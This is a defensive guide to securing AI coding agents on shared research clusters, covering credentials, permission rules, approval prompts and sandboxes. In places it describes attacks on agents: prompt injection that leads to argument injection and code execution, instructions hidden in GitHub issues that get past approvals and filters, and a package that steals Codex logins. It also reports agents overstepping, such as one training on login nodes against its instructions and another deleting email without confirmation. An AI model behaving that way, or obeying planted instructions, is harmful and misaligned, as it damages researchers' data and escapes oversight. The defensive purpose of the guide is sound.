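An agent can reach beyond the machine it runs on, because the credentials stored there also give access to the cluster, code hosts, cloud services and data archives. A credential is a secret that proves identity or allows access, such as a password, an SSH key or an API token (a string that a program sends in place of a password). Someone who copies one can often use it from another machine, long after the agent has stopped.

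### What a researcher's account holds

The table lists common arrangements, though services differ in how long their credentials last.

| Credential | What a thief could do | How long it usually stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| SSH key | Log in to the cluster as the researcher, read and delete files, submit jobs | Indefinitely for an ordinary key; about a day for some keys that sites issue |
| Git token | Copy private repositories and, with write access, change code that colleagues run | Until its expiry date, or until someone revokes it |
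| Cloud key | Read stored data and rent machines at the project's expense | Until someone revokes it; hours for temporary keys |
| Data-repository token | Read embargoed deposits, and perhaps publish files under the researcher's name | Often until someone revokes it |
| Package-publishing token | Release a malicious version of the researcher's software | Minutes to indefinitely, depending on the registry and the release process |
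| The agent's own login | Spend the account's credit and read code and conversations held by the provider | As long as the harness keeps renewing it |

Ordinary SSH keys are a particular problem because researchers create them once and forget them. NERSC's *Using sshproxy* notes that such keys never expire, and the centre no longer accepts them. A passphrase protects a copied key file, but people who want scripts to log in unattended often don't set one.

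The agent's own login is easy to overlook. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, Codex keeps it in a plaintext file in the home directory or in the operating system's credential store. One setting uses the file only if the store is unavailable. Login nodes often lack such a store, so on a cluster the login probably ends up in the file, which any job the researcher runs can usually read. OpenAI tells users to treat the file like a password. For machines without a browser, it prefers that users log in with a one-time code. Its fallback is to copy the file from another machine, which leaves a second copy to protect.

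### How a secret spreads without an attacker

If an agent types the access token for a private dataset into a download command, other users of the login node may be able to see the token in the list of running processes while the command runs. Zheng and colleagues give this example and another in which a token is written into the address of a Git repository. That exposure can last longer, because Git saves the address in the settings of the copied repository.

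The shell may also save the command in its history file. If the agent then moves the download into a job script, the script will contain the token too, perhaps in a directory the whole group can read. A script that prints each command as it runs copies the token into the job's log. When the job fails, the agent reads the log, the harness adds the text to the conversation, and the token goes to the model provider. Purdue RCAC points out that anything an agent reads may also end up in the agent's own logs. The agent may also commit the job script to Git and push it to a public repository. Deleting the token from the script later does not remove it from the repository's history.

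Zheng and colleagues report 127 exposed API keys on Harvard's cluster in about three weeks. They do not state which services the keys belonged to, whether the keys still worked, where they appeared, or whether agents or people exposed them. They also do not say how many owners the keys had, so the keys could have come from many researchers or a few scripts. The monitoring recorded commands on login nodes. If the keys were found there, the count would miss keys in job logs, repositories and requests to models. The figure is good evidence that secrets leak on a shared cluster, but it does not show that agents leak more of them than people do.

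Aalto Scientific Computing advises putting credentials in environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) or in the agent's secret store, and keeping them out of prompts, rule files, repositories and command arguments. Other ordinary users generally cannot see a process's environment variables. But every program started from a shell where they are set inherits them, including a malicious package, and Slurm by default copies them into submitted jobs. If a job prints its environment for debugging, the secret ends up in the job's log. Setting the variable only for the command that needs it avoids most of this exposure.

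Software can also search for secrets and redact them before they reach a log or a model. Zheng and colleagues point out that such a filter breaks legitimate work if it is too aggressive and misses keys if it is too lenient. Once a secret has leaked, nobody can recall all the copies. MIT CSAIL tells users to treat any exposed password or key as compromised, which in practice means replacing it.

### Using a secret without reading it

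Computing centres commonly tell researchers to keep agents away from credential files. NCAR, for instance, advises against running an assistant in a directory that contains SSH keys, tokens or passwords. This advice is sensible but weak on its own. NERSC explains that an agent in workspace-write mode, a common setting that confines its edits to the project directory, can still read everything its user can. Blocking those reads requires a properly configured sandbox.

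An AI agent that cannot read any key files may still be able to use the keys. Many researchers run an SSH key agent, a program unrelated to AI that holds private keys in memory and signs login requests for other programs. The RFC Editor's specification, *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, describes how a user can forward access to this program over an SSH connection, which lets the remote machine use the keys without receiving them.

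In *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*, NERSC recommends settings that turn on SSH agent forwarding. NERSC also suggests using forwarding to reach GitHub from its machines with a key kept on a laptop. An AI agent on NERSC's Perlmutter system might therefore be able to change a researcher's GitHub repositories using a key stored on the researcher's laptop.

An agent can also gain access without handling a key or token itself. An open SSH connection can carry new sessions without a new key check. A logged-in command-line tool for a cloud service adds its stored token to each request. NERSC's machines accept logins from one another without further authentication, so an agent on Perlmutter can log in to the centre's data-transfer nodes.

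A thief who has read a key can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. An agent that can use the key but not read it normally loses access when the connection closes or the researcher logs out. This difference matters less during the session, because a hijacked agent can delete files or copy data as a thief could. The agent may also be able to make its access permanent by creating new credentials, which many services let logged-in users do.

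Hiding key files therefore helps prevent theft but does little to prevent misuse. To limit misuse, a researcher can turn off forwarding, close idle connections and log out of tools before starting the agent. Aalto Scientific Computing recommends that the agent only suggest Git commands, which the user runs in a separate terminal, and that the agent ideally have no access to Git credentials. This interrupts the researcher a few times a day, which seems worthwhile to keep a hijacked agent out of the group's code.

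### The stolen Codex logins

In May 2026, attackers were stealing agents' own logins through codexui-android, a package that let people operate Codex from a web page. Eriksen describes the theft in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, written for the security company Aikido. The package worked as advertised and was harmless for about its first month, but later versions read Codex's login file at every start and sent the contents to a server whose name resembled that of an error-reporting service. The harmful code was only in the package on the npm registry, not in the public source code.

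Hackread's *27,000-Download Codex UI Tool Secretly Stole OpenAI Refresh Tokens* (2026) dates Aikido's disclosure to 27 May, about a month after the theft began. Eriksen puts the package's downloads at 27,000 a week, while TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* gives the higher figure in its title. Two Android apps from the same publisher also downloaded and installed the package, so they may account for some of its weekly downloads. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* counts more than 60,000 downloads of the two apps combined. Eriksen does not report how many logins the attackers obtained. According to Eriksen, the publisher first claimed to have lost control of the npm account, then replaced that comment with one that did not address the findings.

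The stolen file contained an access token, which a program sends with its requests, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. TechRadar reports that a thief could use the tokens to spend the victim's credits, view projects in Codex and impersonate the victim to OpenAI's services. Eriksen claims that the refresh token does not expire and would let a thief impersonate the victim indefinitely.

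That claim seems too strong. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* says a saved login can stop working if the refresh token has expired, someone has revoked it, or another machine has renewed the login first. But the guide gives no fixed lifetime, so a stolen token could be useful for a long time. Codex renews its login when the last renewal is more than about eight days old, which might disable the thief's copy. Renewal would not have helped anyone who kept using the package, because it sent the new tokens at the next start.

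This package looked for the login file, so it would probably have missed a login kept only in the operating system's credential store. Uninstalling the package was not enough to protect victims. Corgea, a security company, advises them to revoke their OpenAI and Codex sessions, recreate the local login and replace any secrets they had pasted into Codex conversations.

### Short-lived keys and narrow scopes

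NERSC's sshproxy service replaces the permanent SSH key with a temporary one. The researcher runs a small program and enters a password followed by a one-time code from a phone. The service returns a key with a signed certificate, which allows logins without further authentication for 24 hours by default. The arrangement predates AI agents. NERSC's *NUG MFA Presentation* (2018) describes one-day keys, as well as longer-lived ones for users who can justify them.

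A key that expires after one day is useless to a thief who later finds it in an old backup or log, but it gives much less protection against an agent that misbehaves while the key is still valid. At the median pace of agents on Harvard's cluster, an agent could make about 5,000 calls before the key expired. Expiry also does not normally close an open SSH session, and it does not cancel jobs the agent has submitted.

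Daily key renewal is tiresome, so some people automate it. A third-party tool, sshproxy-rust, stores both the NERSC password and the secret that generates the one-time codes, so it can obtain new keys without a phone. Anyone who stole both could keep obtaining new keys as old ones expired. NERSC encourages users to keep their authenticator on a different machine from the one they connect with, but storing the secret in this way removes that separation.

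A token's scope, meaning the operations and data it covers, limits the damage possible during its lifetime. *Authentication* describes how NERSC links scope to lifetime for programs registered to use its API. A registration that can run any command or submit jobs works from at most two ranges of network addresses and expires after 48 hours, which NERSC extends to 30 days only after a security review. A registration limited to low-risk operations lasts 60 days and can work from many more address ranges. In both cases, the program uses its private key to obtain access tokens that last about ten minutes.

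Restricting the addresses from which a key can be used is a good defence against someone copying it to another computer, but it does not stop a hijacked agent, which sends its requests from an address the researcher has approved. The ten-minute limit on tokens does not stop it either if the agent can use the private key, because it can keep requesting new tokens until the registration expires.

### Separate accounts and brokers

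A separate account gives the agent its own, smaller set of permissions. On a code host, a researcher may be able to create an account that can reach only one repository. On a cluster, a separate account normally needs the site's agreement, and the group cannot simply share a login. LUMI, for example, bans sharing credentials. NERSC offers collaboration accounts, and a member can use a personal password and code to obtain a one-day key for one. An agent working under such an account would lose the researcher's private permissions but could reach everything the collaboration account can, so the group would need an account with access to little.

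An agent with its own token may still be using a person's account. According to OpenAI's *Access tokens*, the tokens OpenAI offers for unattended Codex runs represent the ChatGPT user who created them and carry that user's Codex access.

A broker is a program that makes requests on the agent's behalf. The agent might ask it to upload a file to a dataset in an archive, without supplying a token. The broker checks the request against its rules, adds the token, sends the request to the archive and returns the answer. The token never enters the conversation, so it cannot leak from there into a log or repository. An SSH key agent is a simple broker for logins, although by default it signs any request it receives.

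The broker has to run where the agent cannot inspect it, preferably under another account or on another machine, because a program running as the same user may be able to read the broker's files or memory. Someone also has to write rules for each service. Without them, the broker prevents theft of the token but still carries out a hijacked agent's requests. Even with strict rules, it may upload the wrong file to the intended dataset.

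### One leak, two tokens

Suppose an agent needs to push code to one repository, but the researcher's account has access to 40. The researcher creates a token, and the agent immediately leaks it into a job log, where it goes unnoticed for 90 days.

| | Permanent, full-access token | One-day, single-repository token |
|---|---|---|
| Thief finds the log after two hours | Access to 40 repositories for almost 90 days | Access to one repository for 22 hours |
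| Thief finds the log after three days | Access to 40 repositories for 87 days | No access |
| Thief tries to delete another project | May succeed | Fails |
| Work for the researcher | Create one token | Create a token each day the agent works |

An access token that covers one repository and expires soon is much safer than a broad, long-lived one if the thief is slow or wants another project. It helps less against a quick thief who wants that repository, because copying a repository usually takes minutes. A malicious change also remains after the token expires and runs whenever a colleague uses the code. An agent that only reads should therefore have a read-only token, and a person should approve changes before they reach the version others use.

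The lack of an expiry date and overly broad permissions both contributed to the October attack on LiteLLM. If the key that the company accidentally published in May had expired after one day, the attackers could not have used it in October. A GitHub token limited to proposing code changes might have kept them out of the release process.

### Multi-factor login and unattended agents

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password or key, often a code or an approval on a phone. Many researchers have to use it. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Two-Factor Authentication* states that the US Department of Energy requires two factors at every gateway that gives shell access to its facilities. The second factor is meant to show that a person is present, which is a problem for an agent that has to work overnight.

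At MIT CSAIL, SSH connections from outside pass through an intermediate machine and require approval through Duo, a phone-based service. An agent cannot answer that request, so CSAIL tells users to connect and approve the login before starting the agent. SSH keeps the connection open, and the agent's connections, including those to other CSAIL machines, pass through it without another approval. In CSAIL's example settings, the shared connection closes after 30 minutes without use. The University of Sheffield's *Tips for working with MFA* recommends the same technique, with a ten-minute limit in its example.

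This is a practical compromise, but the second factor then proves only that the researcher was present when the connection opened, not who issues the commands that follow. It also gives an agent on a laptop a route to the cluster, which removes much of the protection of keeping the agent on the laptop. A researcher who leaves a session open overnight so that the agent can continue has in effect approved everything it does during that time.

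When a connection fails, agents tend to make matters worse by trying again. After repeated failures, CSAIL's servers block the network address they came from, for two minutes at first and twice as long each time after that. The tenth block would last about 17 hours. Colleagues who share the address also lose access. CSAIL therefore instructs agents to stop after a failed connection and wait for the user, without trying another host or login method.

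Expired credentials can set off the same loop. CSAIL's Kerberos tickets, temporary proofs of login, run out during long sessions, and an agent may mistake this for an ordinary login failure. CSAIL provides tools that renew the tickets and forbids scripts that read the user's password from a file as a shortcut. At NERSC, a server that receives an expired key prompts for a password and code without indicating that the key has expired. NERSC's *Getting started with Codex on Perlmutter* tells users of the Codex app to run sshproxy again, typically once a day, when the connection stops authenticating.

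Some work has to run without a person authenticating each day. NERSC reviews requests for longer-lived keys case by case. The University of Manitoba's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) on Grex* asks people who rely on unattended connections not to enrol in MFA yet and to contact support staff about a solution. A long-lived key for an agent is easiest to justify when it permits only a single task, such as copying finished results to an archive, because the agent then needs neither a general shell nor full access to the researcher's account.

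## Permission rules and approval prompts

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can reach, but the agent still does most of its work through the researcher's own account. Written instructions, fixed rules, hooks and approval prompts can each stop a harmful action there. These controls are easy to confuse because "ask before deleting anything" could describe any of them, but they differ in what makes the agent ask.

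### Who enforces each control

A written instruction is text the model reads in the user's request or in a project file such as AGENTS.md. A fixed rule is an entry in the harness's settings that marks a tool, command or path as "allow", "ask" or "deny". A hook checks an action before the harness runs it and can take the circumstances into account, such as whether the command would run on a login node. An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user.

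| Control | Who enforces it | What happens if the model ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nobody outside the model | The action goes ahead unless another control stops it |
| Fixed rule | The harness | The harness blocks the action or asks the user, if the rule matches |
| Hook | The harness, using the script's answer | The harness blocks the action or asks the user, if the script recognises the problem |
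| Approval prompt | The user, while the harness waits | Nothing happens until the user answers |

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ran machine-learning experiments on a shared cluster. Its instructions prohibited training on login nodes, but it did so once early in the project. The researchers then added a wrapper script that rejected training commands outside a Slurm job, so compliance no longer depended on the model. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email anyway.

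Instructions still help, because many mistakes come from not knowing the site. A model that has read where scratch storage is and how to check a Slurm account will probably make fewer of them. NERSC supplies an AGENTS.md file for this purpose but warns that it "does not guarantee correct behavior". Instructions protect least against prompt injection, because the model receives the site's rules and the planted text in the same input.

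Rules, hooks and prompts all check an action before it starts, but the harness does not monitor what a program does once it is running. At that stage, only the operating system can enforce limits, for example through a sandbox.

### Three requests through USC's harness

The University of Southern California's Center for Advanced Research Computing (CARC) installs all four controls for both Claude Code and Codex on the login and compute nodes of its two clusters, so users don't have to set anything up.

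The model first reads a file of cluster rules, which covers the filesystems, storage quotas, software modules and directories to avoid. USC CARC describes this layer as "guidance rather than a hard stop". Fixed permission settings then deny some actions, such as reading private SSH keys, require an approval prompt for others, and turn off the mode that skips prompts. Root, the administrator account, owns the settings files, so users cannot loosen them in the supported client. Finally, a hook checks the command or path in each proposed shell or file action, returns "block", "ask" or "allow", and writes the decision to an audit log.

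Suppose the agent investigating the failed simulation makes three requests.

| Request | What the cluster rules tell the model | What the settings and hook do | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a line in the project's analysis script | Where project files belong | Allow the edit | Nothing |
| Submit a new job | To check the account and partition (the group of nodes) first | Ask | Reads the job script and approves or rejects it |
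| Delete a directory in another group's project storage | Which directories to avoid | Block the deletion, even if Unix permissions would allow it | Nothing |

If the model ignored the cluster rules in all three cases, the edit would go ahead but the user could reverse it with Git, the job would wait for the user, and the deletion would fail. Codex may prompt the user somewhat more often than the table shows, because USC starts it with the "untrusted" approval setting. According to NERSC, that setting lets only known-safe read operations run without approval.

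The job submission is the hardest of the three to check. The user sees the account, partition and resource request, but the job script may start a program whose code is in another file. When the job runs, its commands do not pass through the harness, so the hook cannot examine them. The deletion rule covers only other groups' directories, so protecting a colleague's files in the researcher's own group directory would need a separate rule or a backup.

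USC CARC first tested the hook with an automated program that sent it hundreds of made-up tool calls, without executing them, and confirmed that it blocked, asked about or allowed each one as expected. Staff then ran the agents through more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster during a maintenance window and used the results to tune the rules. Testing permitted as well as forbidden actions was sensible, because a hook that keeps interrupting ordinary work encourages people to avoid it. USC CARC does not report how many scenarios went wrong before the tuning. The tests also cannot show how the hook handles commands that nobody thought to include.

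USC CARC also acknowledges that users can install their own copy of the client, and says that a hard boundary across the whole cluster would need network and credential controls too. The harness can prevent many accidents for researchers who want its protection, but it does little to stop someone determined to run an agent without it.

### Why approving commands by name fails

An "allow" rule often approves a program by name because it seems harmless, but many ordinary programs have options that write files or start other programs. An agent allowed to run a file-search tool without asking may therefore be able to run almost anything, and an attacker can plant text that tells the agent which option to use. Security researchers call this flaw argument injection.

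Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* reports the flaw in three popular agents. (RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker can run code on someone else's machine.) The security company does not name the agents because the vendors were still dealing with its reports. In each agent, a single prompt was enough to run code without the user's approval.

One of the three products let the agent run software tests with any options, including one that changes which program runs them. Another filtered out the best-known dangerous options, but the researchers found two approved programs that could together create a file and execute it. The third used tool handlers, small functions that each build one kind of command from the model's input. Its search handler did not separate the search term from the program's options, so the program treated a term written like an option as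 an option.

Better filters are hard to write. Blocking every option would make the programs useless, and blocking selected ones requires knowing what hundreds of options do, alone and in combination. Trail of Bits therefore recommends a sandbox as the main defence, because it limits the damage whichever option the agent uses. Where a sandbox is not possible, the company recommends tool handlers that check their input and put a separator before it, so that the program treats what follows as data. It advises developers who use neither to cut their lists of approved commands drastically, and all developers to log every command.

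Handlers suit fixed operations such as searching files, but researchers also need agents to run newly written programs. A rule that allows Python by name permits anything a Python script can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it describes as practically equivalent to allowing any command. Claude Code sets these broad rules aside in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions, but applies them again when the user switches to another mode.

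### IBM's two penetration tests

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two authorised attacks that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 to find weaknesses in proprietary agent products. One product relied on both user approval and command filtering, and neither stopped the attack.

That product was an assistant for resolving GitHub issues. When a developer tagged an issue, the assistant read it, searched the code and proposed a fix. It could run only approved commands, and its developers had banned some dangerous options. The testers found that an outsider who could only read the code and open issues could get the assistant to run arbitrary commands on its host. From the host, the testers reached cloud storage holding copies of other repositories connected to the service.

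The testers had hidden their instructions in text that GitHub does not display, so the developer who tagged the issue approved only what the page showed. This contradicts the development team's argument that a user who tags an issue consents to everything the agent then does.

The command filter was open to argument injection. It also matched commands against fixed patterns and skipped its list of banned commands once it found an approved command, so an attacker could attach a banned command to an approved one. The company's existing monitoring did not flag the activity because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

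The other product let users build chatbots with their own tools. It ran any Python code they supplied without filtering it. The container that ran the code had unrestricted outbound network access and held certificates and details of internal services. Some files also remained between sessions, which could have let one user read another's data.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, fine-grained access control, checks on input and output, and logs of the agent's internal activity as well as its commands. Access would depend on who the user is, how sensitive the data are and what the agent is doing. Such rules can be hard to write correctly. In a separate review of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the team found rules at so many levels that users could easily misconfigure them.

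Two products are too few to show how common these flaws are. The testers also had the first product's source code, although they say a determined attacker could have managed without it. User approval seems likely to fail on research clusters too, where a person may glance at a job log and approve its analysis without noticing a planted line.

### How people answer approval prompts

At the median pace on Harvard's cluster, 3.53 calls a minute, eight hours of continuous activity would produce about 1,700 calls (3.53 × 60 × 8). If every call needed approval and each decision took ten seconds, the user would spend about 4.7 hours answering prompts. Harnesses normally run many calls without approval, so the real number of prompts would be lower. But if only one call in 20 needed approval, the user would still see about 85 prompts, or one every five to six minutes.

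Users approve almost every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. These rates do not prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were presumably safe.

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one asking to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

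The testers knew they were being evaluated, but mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them. A researcher might be more careful with a group's only copy of its data. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. The testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation.

The prompts themselves may be part of the problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the user one line containing the raw command, which gives little information about its effect. A request to run a package's setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of file misuse. In 80 of the 105,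 the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both.

Experience and knowledge do not seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, compared with 43% among those who did not. This difference remained after the study adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though it doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

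*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and the low detection rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests that respondents may overstate how carefully they read requests.

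An automated reviewer, such as auto mode, can replace the user in approving commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's request, it missed 17%. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Attacks designed for the classifier may also get past it much more often than in these tests, as Rehberger's results showed. Auto mode is probably still an improvement for a researcher who would otherwise approve everything.

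### Fewer prompts for more serious actions

The argument for reserving prompts for rare, irreversible actions is that an unusual request is easier to miss after dozens of routine ones. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Users also treat larger decisions differently. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although many of the rejected plans may have been unsuitable rather than dangerous.

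Reducing the number of prompts is not enough to prevent unwanted actions. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Others set their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. The tasks were not technical and the session was short, so the percentages may not apply to researchers. But an "ask" rule only postpones a decision, so "deny" is safer for anything the agent should never need to do.

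One reasonable division for a research cluster would be the following.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files in a project that Git tracks | Allow | The researcher can reverse a bad edit |
| Submit a short test job | Allow, within a Slurm limit | A mistake costs little |
| Submit a large job | Ask | Nobody can recover the computing time |
| Delete data that has no backup | Ask | The loss may be permanent |
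| Push code to a shared repository | Ask | Colleagues may run it before anyone notices a problem |
| Read SSH keys or change another group's files | Deny | The task should not require it |

This is looser than USC's arrangement, which asks before every job submission. Zheng and colleagues found that agents on Harvard's cluster took a median of 16.3 minutes between job submissions, including checking and editing. At that pace, one agent would produce about 29 submission prompts in eight hours. That is manageable but enough for approval to become a habit, and several agents working at once would multiply the number. A threshold in GPU-hours would limit prompts to large jobs, but it would need to be paired with another limit to catch an agent that submits many small ones.

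The prompt should also show what the action would do. For a deletion, it should show the full path, the number of files, their owners and whether a backup exists. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact changes to a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. In one incident from Anthropic's own log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A prompt showing the job's name, owner and running time, rather than just its number, might have helped the user catch the mistake.

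Whether an action can be undone is a poor guide to whether it exposes confidential data. Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, but the agent may send the file's contents to an outside model. Confidential data therefore need a "deny" rule or a separate account.

NERSC recommends having the agent propose a plan first, so the user can catch wrong assumptions before any command runs. This replaces many small decisions with one that people seem to take more seriously. But the agent can still depart from an approved plan unless something checks its later actions against it, which requires task-specific rules.

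For routine work on projects under version control, NERSC recommends a Codex setting that lets the agent work freely inside the project directory and ask for approval only when it needs to go further, for example to write elsewhere or use a blocked network connection. This reduces the number of prompts, and those that remain usually warrant review. However, an agent that asks for approval overnight has to wait until the researcher responds. Codex's "never" setting avoids the delay by not asking, and the agent then does what it can within its sandbox.

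## Sandboxes and containers on shared clusters

A sandbox continues to restrict a command while it runs, after the harness has allowed it to start. If the agent's Python script tries to delete a colleague's data, the operating system can block the deletion even if nobody has read the script. The protection depends on which files and connections the sandbox leaves open, and on a cluster it often leaves more of them open than a researcher expects.

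### How Linux limits a process

A Linux program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox changes how the kernel handles these calls, and a virtual machine gives the program a different kernel.

Three Linux features can limit a script that an agent runs, such as one that tries to read the researcher's SSH key. Landlock attaches a list of permitted directories to the script's process, and the kernel blocks attempts to open anything else. A mount namespace gives the process its own arrangement of directories, which can leave out the one containing the key. Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can't protect a particular file, because its filter has no access to file names, but it can block a whole kind of request, such as opening a network socket. Any program the script starts inherits the same limits.

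Sandboxing tools combine these features. Bubblewrap, which Codex uses on Linux, sets up namespaces and can add a seccomp filter before it starts a command. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that instead uses Landlock for rules it can fix in advance, such as which directories are writable. The tool uses seccomp to block some system calls and pass a few others to a supervising process, which can decide, for example, whether to allow a connection to a particular address.

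| Mechanism | What it limits | What the process still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Files the process can open or change, and TCP ports | The kernel and every permitted directory |
| Mount namespace | Directories the process can see or write to | The kernel, every mounted directory and, without further settings, the network |
| seccomp | Types of system call | The kernel and any file the remaining calls can open |
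| Bubblewrap | Files and, if configured, the network and system calls | The kernel and the directories its settings include |
| Container | Much the same, with packaged software added | The kernel, the mounted directories and often the network |
| Virtual machine | Everything outside its virtual hardware | The physical machine, the virtualisation software, and any shared folder or clipboard |

Every mechanism in the table except the virtual machine relies on the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can defeat it. Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from Sandlock's threat model and recommend small virtual machines for running hostile code from many users. Kernel flaws are perhaps a smaller concern for a researcher on a cluster, because all the users of a login node already share its kernel and the site relies on it to keep them apart. A project directory that somebody left writable is a more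 likely cause of loss.

Sandboxes also add little delay. Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times of 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap and similar tools, and 300 for Docker containers. At the median pace of agents on Harvard's cluster, starting a new Docker container for every call would add only about one second per minute, though Wang and Zheng argue that container start-up is too slow for agents that run many short commands.

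### Read-only, workspace-write and full access

Most harnesses offer similar sandbox modes, and NERSC describes three. Read-only mode is for inspecting files. Workspace-write mode, the usual default, also lets the agent edit files in the project directory and run routine commands there. Full-access mode removes the technical limits, and NERSC advises using it only in an isolated environment such as a suitably configured container.

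In Codex, workspace-write also allows writing to the system's temporary directories and keeps the network off for the agent's commands unless the user turns it on. The directories that hold Git's records and Codex's own settings stay read-only even inside the project, presumably because a script planted in either could run later, outside the sandbox. Because Git's directory is read-only, the agent generally has to ask before committing its work.

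Codex's workspace-write mode restricts changes to files far more than reading. By default, commands can still read SSH keys and the data of unrelated projects. That material can leave the cluster even when commands have no network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox applies to the commands Codex runs, while Codex itself still has to connect to its model. If a command prints a key, the key is therefore sent to the model provider.

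In Li's example of projects A and B, workspace-write would therefore not stop a hijacked agent from reading project B's data and passing them to the model service. It would stop the agent from altering the data, and with network access off, the agent's commands could not send the data directly to an attacker. The researcher has to add rules that deny read access to project B. NERSC notes that custom Codex profiles can protect sensitive paths, such as the `.env` files where programs often keep passwords.

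NERSC suggests that researchers using this mode create a working directory in home or scratch storage, copy in the files the agent should change, and start the agent there. Shared project data stay where they are, and the agent can read them for context but needs permission to change them. This suits large datasets because only the files that will change need copying. It protects colleagues' files from mistakes but is unsuitable for confidential data, which the agent could still read.

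### Why computing centres disagree about containers

LUMI tells users to run their agent in a container to control its access to files. Aalto Scientific Computing also recommends containers as a stronger form of isolation. Purdue RCAC, however, warns that running an agent in a container "does not sandbox it on RCAC clusters". The advice is consistent because a container hides only the directories that are not mounted into it, so how well it isolates files depends on the mounts.

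Clusters mostly use Apptainer, formerly called Singularity. Docker normally needs a background service with administrator rights, and *ProRL Agent* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, notes that clusters typically forbid such services. Apptainer runs as an ordinary user process. Researchers mainly use it to run packaged software on data already on the cluster, so it is convenient for their usual directories to appear inside the container.

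Purdue's configuration mounts the home directory, scratch space and, on clusters that have it, project space as writable. An agent in this container has different software but can change the same files as it could outside. If it ran `rm -rf $VAR/*` with the variable unset, it would still delete the researcher's data. Purdue RCAC considers this kind of accident, on a mount the user had forgotten, more likely than an escape from the container.

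Purdue recommends running Apptainer with those mounts disabled and keeping the harness's approval settings on. Aalto advises exposing only the project directories the task requires, and offers a tool that runs AI agents in an Apptainer container with restricted access. A researcher who follows LUMI's advice on a cluster configured like Purdue's, but leaves the mounts unchanged, would gain very little protection.

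For the failed simulation, a suitable container might mount the analysis code as writable and the input files and logs as read-only, and leave out the home directory and any SSH agent connection. Apptainer also passes the user's environment variables into the container by default, so a token stored in one of them would be readable inside unless the researcher clears it.

For agents that run without approval prompts, NERSC suggests a container with read-only mounts of shared data and no network access. *ProRL Agent* describes a way to run such a container without administrator rights. One option cuts off the outside network, and another simulates administrator rights inside the container so that the agent can install packages. The simulated rights give the user no additional permissions on mounted files.

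If a container has no network access, a harness running inside it cannot reach a model hosted elsewhere. The harness can run outside and send only its commands into the container, but its built-in file tools then need the same restrictions. Alternatively, the harness can stay inside if network rules let the container connect only to the model service.

### Five set-ups compared

The table assumes that the researcher has an SSH key in their home directory and can write to a project's shared storage. The entries on submitting jobs are inferences from how Slurm receives requests.

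| Set-up | Can the agent read the SSH key? | Can it alter project data? | Can its commands reach the internet? | Can it submit a job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the site allows it | Yes |
| Workspace-write, with Codex's defaults | Yes, unless a rule denies it | Only in the working directory | No, unless the user allows it | Probably not while the network is off |
| Apptainer with Purdue's mounts | Yes | Yes | Usually, because Apptainer shares the host's network by default | Yes, if it can reach Slurm's commands |
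| Container with chosen read-only mounts and no network | No, if the home directory is left out | No, except in directories mounted as writable | No | No |
| Virtual machine | No, unless someone copies or shares the key | Only data copied or shared with it as writable | Usually | Only with a connection and a login to the cluster |

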